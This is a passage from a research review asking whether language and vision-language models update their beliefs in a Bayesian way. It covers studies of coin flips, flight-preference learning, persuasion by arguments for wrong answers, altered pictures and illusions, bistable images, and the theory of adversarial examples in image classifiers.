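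Other work finds errors in both directions. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open chat models with 3 to 70 billion weights on sequences of 100 coin flips. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, and larger models' predictions often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The overshooting may partly reflect the prompt, which told the model to predict the next flip and gave it two options. After 75 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 76/102, or about 75%, but a model trained to pick the best answer might put nearly all its probability on heads even while treating the coin as only 75% likely to land that way.

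This explanation is less plausible for the results in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), where models searched for the best combination of experimental conditions. All the models overreacted to new data, both in their written reasoning and the experiments they chose.

### Learning a traveller's preferences

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to ordinary conversation in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, then learns which one the traveller wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 possible travellers has fixed preferences, which the model has to infer from five rounds of choices.

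A program called the Bayesian Assistant gives every possible set of preferences the same prior probability. After each round, it rules out the sets that don't fit the traveller's choice. The researchers tested the program and the language models on new flights after each round. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
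| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the language models improved little after the first round. Prompting them to reason step by step, describing the flights purely in numbers and running 30 rounds instead of five did not help much. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. An assumption like this resembles a prior so strong that the traveller's choices barely change it.

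Qiu and colleagues then trained three models on two versions of recorded conversations. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, it made the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, many of which were wrong. All three models did better after training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations. Gemma 2 9B reached 76%, compared with 61% after training on the correct answers. Llama 3 8B reached 75% compared with 62%, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 68% compared with 53%. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations also helped with choosing hotels and shopping online, which the models had not been trained on.

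The difference between training on the traveller's real choices and training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses probably comes from noise in a limited dataset. After one round, the best possible guess is right only 58% of the time, so in the other 42% of cases the traveller chooses a flight that the evidence does not favour. The Assistant's guesses remove this noise. With enough data, training on the real choices should have the same effect, so the result probably does not conflict with the argument that prediction training favours Bayesian forecasts.

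The guesses show which flight is most probable but not by how much, so a model trained on them can learn which flight to recommend without learning how confident to be. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* found that the trained versions of Gemma were more decisive than the Bayesian Assistant. The version trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When the version trained on guesses disagreed, it usually favoured the Bayesian Assistant's second choice.

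The same study used probes to look for beliefs about the traveller inside the network. The probes recovered these beliefs best from the middle layers, and more accurately in the version trained on guesses. Inserting a different belief changed that version's recommendations somewhat. Moving its beliefs into the version trained on correct answers improved the recommendations but did not close the gap between the two versions. This is evidence that the network relies, but only partly, on something like a posterior. The accuracy of the recovered beliefs did not predict how closely the model's probabilities for the three flights matched the Bayesian ones.

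### Applying the rule by calculation

More recent models do much better when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six experiments to distinguish them. The prompt stated the prior probability of each class and the probabilities governing the experimental results. Given the results, the model output its posterior, which the researchers compared with the exact posterior.

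Without extended reasoning, none of the five open models tested was accurate. The newer ones often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the posteriors were nearly exact, and the remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. In a harder version, where the likelihoods had no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one and made up the results. When it could run Python code, it came close to the correct posterior.

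Filbry and colleagues also looked for contradictions between stated probabilities, such as 60% for one outcome and 50% for its opposite. When they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced contradictions in more than half the scenarios. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. Imran and colleagues read each probability from a separate copy, so their method may miss consistency that a model would show within one conversation.

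These results show that current models can apply Bayes' rule when the problem gives the numbers. They do not show that a model weighs the interpretations of a riddle in the same way, because a riddle gives no prior or likelihood. Jang and colleagues found that extended reasoning made several models perform worse on altered puzzles.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

An edit can also present evidence as an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. When a model got a question right, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, written by a model instructed to defend that option, and asked again. Extended reasoning was off. In the results below, each model saw arguments it had written in an earlier session, either with no author named or with a note saying that it had written them.

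| Model | Flips, anonymous argument | Flips, argument described as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The study calls these frontier models, although several are small and all of them predate the strongest models of late 2026.

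Changing an answer after reading an argument can be rational, depending on who would have made that argument and under what circumstances. Suppose an honest stranger argues for whichever of four options seems right to them, is correct 80% of the time, and is equally likely to choose each wrong option when mistaken. They argue for a given option with probability 0.8 if it is right and 0.2/3 if a different one is. If they argue for an option other than the reader's answer, the Bayes factor is therefore 12 in favour of their option over the reader's.

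If the reader is 90% sure of their answer and divides the remaining 10% evenly among the three alternatives, their answer leads each alternative by 27 to 1 before the argument and still leads by 2.25 to 1 after it. If the reader is only 60% sure, the initial lead is 4.5 to 1, and the argument should reverse it.

The arguments in this experiment were much weaker evidence than that. Models agreed to defend a wrong option about 87% of the time when asked. Even if they always agreed to defend a right one, the existence of an argument would have a Bayes factor of only 1/0.87, or about 1.15. Any further evidence has to come from the argument's content. But the prompt did not explain how the argument was produced, so a model could reasonably have treated it as an honest objection.

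If two sessions of the same model freely reached different answers, each answer would have equal support, and a Bayesian who knew only this should consider them equally probable. An argument from another session of the same model could therefore deserve more weight than one from a stranger of doubtful reliability. This might justify some of the increase in flips, 7.1 percentage points on average, when the prompt attributed the argument to the model. But the model was told only that it had written the reasoning when asked the same question, not that it had been instructed to defend a wrong answer. A Bayesian who knew about the instruction would have no reason to give the argument extra weight.

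The content did make some difference. Averaged over models, flip rates ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics, where a reader can check each step, to 80.8% in moral disputes. Using the most effective argument for each question raised one model's flip rate by 23.6 points. But lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten barely changed the average. When models faced each other's arguments, which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument explained 12.0%.

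A Bayesian account could attribute the differences between models to their initial confidence or to the reliability they assigned to the argument. The study measured neither, so it can't establish that the updates were the wrong size. It also did not test whether good arguments correct wrong answers. A model is responding to evidence if it mostly gives up wrong answers, and deferring to the challenge if it gives up right and wrong answers equally readily. *BASIL* (2025) tests deference more directly by asking for a model's probability beforehand and comparing its later answer with the posterior implied by that probability.

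### Can the account be wrong?

A suitable Bayes factor can explain any single flip. If the odds of an answer go from 99 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour, a Bayes factor of 297 accounts for the change, and the flip alone could not contradict this explanation. Psychologists had this dispute earlier about human minds. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and the penalties for errors until almost any behaviour looks optimal, and that Bayesian theories rarely predict data better than simpler alternatives.

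Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis the same year. They distinguished the Bayesian approach, a general framework for building models, from the particular models built with it. An experiment can refute a particular model with a stated prior and likelihood, they argued, but no single experiment can refute the framework, which researchers should judge by whether it leads to useful models. They also criticized Bowers and Davis for not comparing the approach with specific alternatives.

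Wu adds that the complaint about arbitrary priors does not apply to theories that tie priors to evidence, or to models that learn their priors from earlier experience. These replies are sound, but they protect a claim about language models only if its numbers are fixed in advance, because the bare claim that a model is Bayesian under some prior has almost no content.

Bayesian updating is easier to test in language models than in people, because researchers can prompt a fresh copy for its prior before showing it any evidence. Imran and colleagues measured both the prior and the likelihood this way, and the updates were smaller than Bayes' rule predicts. Gupta and colleagues measured the prior separately but fitted the rate of forgetting to the same updates it was meant to explain. Filbry and colleagues avoided this problem in the protein task by stating the prior and likelihoods in the prompt,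 though they were testing whether the model could calculate with given probabilities.

The coin tests of Samanta and colleagues and the flight task of Qiu and colleagues compare models' answers with Bayesian updating from a prior that the researchers chose. A language model could fail because it started from a different prior, but this explains less of the failure as evidence accumulates, and little of it after 100 coin flips.

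The other studies leave more room to adjust the Bayesian account to fit the results. Bigelow and colleagues did not measure the prior probability of a pattern, so the length at which GPT-3.5 switched could fit many priors. The persona experiments did not measure their prior separately either, though their predictions on held-out data could have failed. Studies of altered riddles have so far measured how well models remember the originals, but not the prior odds of the trick reading or the Bayes factor of the edit.

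## Images: altered pictures, illusions and adversarial examples

Vision-language models take both pictures and text as input. Asking one to count the legs of a five-legged dog in a photograph is much like giving it an altered riddle. The usual answer, four, has a strong prior, but the picture contains evidence against it. Pictures have an advantage over riddles in that researchers can separately test whether the model can see the change.

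### Extra legs and extra stripes

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had one AI model list 100 well-known animals and another draw each from the side and then add a leg. They kept 91 animals whose extra leg was clearly visible, 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also altered the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by giving Adidas a fourth stripe, and wrote programs to add or remove one star or stripe on 20 national flags. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

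The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of them answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly.

| Altered pictures | Average accuracy | By type |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | Birds 1.01%, mammals 2.50% |
| Logos | 6.13% | Shoes 17.57%, cars 0.44% |
| Flags | 9.25% | Stars 11.79%, stripes 4.52% |

The usual number of legs accounted for 94.14% of the wrong answers about animals. This suggests a strong prior, but the differences within each row suggest that visual perception matters too. A logo takes up less of the picture on a car than on a shoe, and stripes touch each other, unlike stars.

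GPT-5 did better on the full test, which also included chess pieces, game boards, illusions and patterned grids. It scored 30.72%, compared with 20.25% for the best of the original five models. Much of the gain came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, but it scored 4.76% on animals.

### A strong prior or poor eyesight

These two explanations are connected because a prior can decide the answer only if the evidence leaves room for doubt, as with the coded messages. Vo and colleagues looked for the visual evidence inside LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model whose language part has 0.5 billion weights. They trained a linear probe on the output of its vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The full model scored 49.71%, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged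 animals.

The researchers conclude that the language part overrides what the encoder detects. But an ideal Bayesian might do the same. A yes-or-no reading that is right 95.26% of the time has a Bayes factor of about 20, so anyone who thinks that fewer than one mammal in 21 has five legs should still answer "four". The probe had also been trained on thousands of labelled pictures made for this distinction, while the full model had not. The full model scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, where it had no familiar answer to rely on, so part of its failure on animals was poor counting.

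Another of their experiments weakened the prior directly by showing GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a normal animal and an altered one, both correctly labelled, then hinting that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, so much of its failure came from the prior. With o4-mini, the share of answers giving the usual count fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. In nearly four cases out of five, it now gave some other wrong number. Its strong prior had masked poor perception, so even when all of a model's errors match the usual count, we cannot assume that it sees the right one.

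This makes a larger test on newer models harder to interpret. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. The models chose among four possible counts, with extended reasoning off. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the open models highlighted in the study, reached 64.6% on altered pictures.

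People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, which shows that the pictures were clear, although each human answer was a majority vote of 25 people. Accuracy is higher than in the earlier study, but the two can't be compared directly because the pictures differ and guessing alone would score 25% here. This study tested none of the strongest models of late 2026. Kelly and colleagues did test such models, and found that most of the models' errors on easy questions involved reading images.

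Alzahrani and colleagues argue that a model with poor vision would spread its errors over many counts, but the o4-mini result shows that it need not do so when its prior is strong. Their other results suggest that both poor vision and strong priors matter. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, as expected if the models count poorly. Models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, but only 22% to 36% of those with a part added. A Bayesian observer might show the same asymmetry, because one leg often hides behind another in ordinary photographs. Seeing three legs is therefore weak evidence against four, whereas an extra tail is hard to explain away.

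Several changes to the test raised accuracy slightly. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures were altered and the counts might be unrealistic. Extended reasoning added 3.8 points in the four models tested with it. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word made almost no difference, so recognising the animal in the picture is enough to prompt the usual count. The small effect of the warning is hard to reconcile with a purely Bayesian explanation, since a direct statement that counts may be unusual should weaken the prior considerably. Models in coin-flip tests similarly made poor use of a stated bias.

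All these studies infer the strength of the prior from the errors it is supposed to explain. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures it separately. The models filled a gap in a caption, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", for a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. To get the prior odds, the researchers withheld the picture and divided the probability of the model's preferred word by that of the correct word. Across 2,839 items, all five models, which had 4 to 12 billion weights, made more errors when the prior for the preferred word was stronger.

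The effect was small when a model could answer simple questions about the picture correctly, with accuracy 1.8 to 7.8 points lower if the preferred word had at least 99% of the two words' combined probability. Rewording a caption to weaken the prior, such as from "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her", could change the word the model chose for the same picture. The researchers selected these examples to show that such flips occur, so the examples don't measure how often they do. Their regression also used the prior as a probability, which treats 99% and 99.99% as nearly equal although the odds differ about a hundredfold. It therefore can't show whether the models weighted the prior as Bayes' rule requires.

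### Illusions that are not there

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, drew a version in which one line really is much longer, and similarly removed the illusion from nine other well-known images. The duck that can also be seen as a rabbit, for example, became an ordinary duck. People have no trouble with these pictures. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini were best at recognising the real illusions, but they also described most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they described nearly all of the look-alikes that way.

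That phrase is some evidence, and a reader who trusted it might look for a trick. But it doesn't justify reporting equal lengths for lines that plainly differ, and the models often failed without it. They also described some simple control pictures as illusions. The test used only one look-alike per illusion, so it shows that the failure occurs but gives a poor estimate of how often.

Vo and colleagues used more pictures, with several versions of six illusions. Their alterations reversed the correct answer to the same yes-or-no question. The five models were right about 78.02% of the originals, where the well-known answer was correct, and 23.74% of the altered versions, so they still gave that answer to about 76% of the altered pictures. On average, the edits changed the odds of the well-known answer by a factor of only about 1.1, compared with about 19 for the altered riddles of Fascendini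 and colleagues. Some of the edits were subtle, so the models may have failed to see them. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better on the altered versions than on the originals.

### Pictures with two valid readings

The original duck-rabbit has no single right answer, so it is useful for studying how a model weighs two readings when the evidence is balanced. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, a 2024 benchmark of such pictures, found that models usually mentioned only one reading and that all of them favoured the duck.

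Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, rotated the duck-rabbit picture one degree at a time and recorded the probability of words for each animal. In five models of the LLaVA family, the duck was more probable at the usual angle, but a slight rotation made the rabbit more probable. To check that the models had not just memorised a famous image, the researchers generated 50 new pictures that look like a duck one way up and a rabbit when turned. Depending on the model, the preferred reading reversed at some angle in 37 to 44 of them.

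Adding "It's Easter" to the question also made the rabbit more likely. But when the picture showed only a duck, verbal cues like this left the rabbit with almost no probability. This difference is expected if cues add to the log-odds. A cue with a Bayes factor of 20 would raise a reading from 50% to 95%, but from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 5,000. As with the steering experiments, other additive processes would fit the results equally well.

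The models rarely named both animals. Even near the tie, only about 10% of the probability went to answers that did, compared with at least 98% for pictures of a duck beside a rabbit. A Bayesian would also rarely name both, because the duck-rabbit is a drawing of one animal. The models gave "1" a probability of 88% to 99% when asked how many objects it contained. A Bayesian who is undecided between a duck and a rabbit should say "duck" half the time and "rabbit" half the time, so the rarity of answers naming both does not show that a model commits to one candidate instead of averaging.

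*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) examined where one of these models settles on a reading. For 69 two-reading pictures, the study identified features in the vision encoder's activity that correspond to each reading. Both sets of features were active for 50 of the pictures. Strengthening one set sometimes changed the captions of pictures with a dominant reading, but never the captions of pictures that can be seen as a young or an old woman. This suggests that the encoder passes on both candidates and that later parts of the model choose between them. A Bayesian account of the network's internal workings would also need the strength of each set to match the probability of its reading, which these findings don't establish.

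### Reading a classifier's output as a posterior

An image classifier has a simpler task, which is to assign a picture one label from a fixed list. It computes a score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise log loss, so the argument about next-token prediction also applies to them, with labels in place of words. Average loss is lowest when the output for each label is its posterior probability. The difference between two labels' scores is then their log odds.

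This interpretation depends on the conditions of training. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of cats and dogs and gives a blurred picture a 50% probability of being a dog. In a shelter where 90% of the animals are dogs, the right figure is 90%, but the classifier has no information about that proportion. Shown a teapot, it must divide its probability between cat and dog because it has no other labels. A network that has memorised its training pictures can also be far too confident about new ones. As with rare texts, the loss argument barely constrains the output for pictures that almost never occur in training.

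Adversarial examples exploit this last gap. They are pictures with changes too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the classifier give a different label. A change that people can't see can sometimes still carry evidence about the label, so these examples don't necessarily refute a Bayesian account.

### When a tiny change should flip the label

Suppose that pictures of class A and class B differ along a single line, with A centred at 0 and B at 10. Both have a spread (standard deviation) of 1 in every direction, and the two classes are equally common. At position t along the line, the log odds of A are

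10 × (5 − t).

A typical picture of class A starts at t = 0 and has to move 5 units along this line before its label flips. Adding pixels makes no difference, because only movement along the line counts.

Now suppose that the classes have the same centre in some direction, but A has a spread of only 0.01 there while B has a spread of 1. All the A pictures might share a nearly constant background, for instance. The log odds of A in that direction are

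log(1/0.01) − (t²/2) × (1/0.01² − 1/1²) ≈ 4.6 − 5,000t².

| Change to an A picture | Log odds of A, equal spreads | Log odds of A, unequal spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.9 | 4.1 |
| 0.03 | 49.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 49.6 | −3.4 |
| 5 | 0 | about −125,000 |

When the two classes have unequal spreads, a change of 0.04 correctly flips the label from A to B. Only about one A picture in 16,000 lies that far from the centre, so the change is strong evidence for B even if nobody can see it. Small changes rarely flip the label from B to A, because most B pictures lie far from the boundary.

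Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, proved general versions of both results. They described each class as a mixture of Gaussians, each spread widely along a thin sheet in the space of possible pictures. If all the sheets are equally thin and stretched, then as their thickness shrinks to zero, almost no picture can be flipped by a change smaller than half the shortest distance between sheets of different classes. If every Gaussian in one class is paired with one in the other class that is much broader in its thinnest direction, almost any picture lies very close to the boundary. Neither result depends on the number of pixels.

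### Networks that are fragile where the best classifier is not

Richardson and Weiss tested trained networks against a known optimum. They fitted such mixtures to real photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then drew new pictures from them. Because they knew the probability of every picture under each class, they could compute the optimal classifier exactly. They created 15 two-way tasks, such as smiling or not smiling, and made two versions of each, one with equally thin sheets and one with a broad extra Gaussian in each class.

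The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. For faces, people can hardly see changes below about 1.5, while changes of about 3 make a picture clearly different. In the male-or-female task, flipping the optimal classifier's answer took an average change of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one, as the theory predicts.

The researchers then trained convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, on the symmetric versions. The networks labelled ordinary pictures accurately in all 15 tasks, but much smaller changes fooled them. In the smiling task, the average change needed to fool the network was 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the optimal classifier. Making the networks wider or deeper didn't help, nor did training them on up to a million pictures. When an older method, a support vector machine with a curved boundary,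 was trained on the same pictures, it took a change of 2.23 to fool it. The data therefore contained the information needed for a robust classifier, but training the networks did not extract it.

Training the networks on adversarial examples made them robust only at a setting that also reduced their accuracy considerably. Convolutional networks were also more fragile than the curved support vector machine on real photographs. However, nobody knows the optimal classifier for real photographs, and on one set showing everyday objects and animals, the support vector machine was 7% less accurate than the network.

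For the symmetric tasks, this is clear evidence that a network's output is not the true posterior everywhere. On ordinary pictures, the network's label nearly always matches the one given by Bayes' rule, but a tiny change to those pictures can shift its output as much as overwhelming evidence should. Vision-language models make the opposite mistake when they overlook a dog's fifth leg. The loss argument doesn't rule out either error, because five-legged dogs and carefully aimed pixel changes are both very rare in training data.

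### Interference between features

Richardson and Weiss blame the learning method without identifying what goes wrong inside the network. A more recent explanation starts from superposition. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature of its input, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in its internal activity. A layer with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and each feature then slightly affects the reading of others:

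reading of feature j = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j),

where a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction. In ordinary pictures, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can add it up deliberately. If 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising every one of them by 0.1 adds 1 to the target's reading, the same as adding the feature itself at strength 1.

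Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze 100 features into 20 numbers and recover them. Making the features rarer in the data led the networks to pack in more of them, which is called superposition, and this generally made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, so the effect runs both ways. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only the effect of this training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. The internal activity of versions trained to resist attacks was easier to separate into features, which suggests less overlap. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean pictures did in the last layer examined.

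In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted which small changes to an input would fool a network. In their artificial task, a network that passed all its information through a narrow layer had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. They calculated the most effective small change from the overlaps between the directions representing the classes in that layer. Attacks found by a standard search program pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

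In image classifiers, the evidence depends on how narrow the layer is. Stevinson and colleagues tested how well the overlaps predicted an attack's effect on classes other than its original and target. In vision transformers with ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded in the wider networks, so the researchers claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

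### Where the two accounts differ

The two explanations can both be right. On the symmetric data of Richardson and Weiss, superposition could be why learning fails. Their predictions differ on asymmetric data, where the optimal classifier is itself fragile. A network that learned the true posterior there would be easy to fool even if its features did not overlap. If superposition were the main cause of fragility, removing the overlap should make the network robust on both kinds of data.

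The two accounts also differ about which attacks work on more than one network. If a change flips the optimal classifier's answer, it should also flip the answer of any network that has learned the posterior accurately, however the network arranges its features. Under the superposition account, an attack should carry over only between networks with similar overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues confirmed this in their artificial task. Networks whose training data led them to nearly identical arrangements shared 98% of successful attacks, while those with unrelated arrangements shared only 5%, although all were more than 95% accurate. Attacks that depend so heavily on how a network arranges its features can't reflect evidence in the picture.

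Richardson and Weiss found that widening the convolutional networks did not make them more robust, even though it gave their features more room. This is mild evidence against superposition as the whole explanation. But a wider network may represent more features, and Richardson and Weiss did not measure how much the features overlapped. Their tasks also had only two classes, which don't need to share directions in the final layer. Any harmful interference would therefore have to arise earlier in the network, whereas the most precise predictions of Stevinson and colleagues concern the final layer. Training networks with different amounts of overlap on both the symmetric and asymmetric pictures would test the two accounts against each other.
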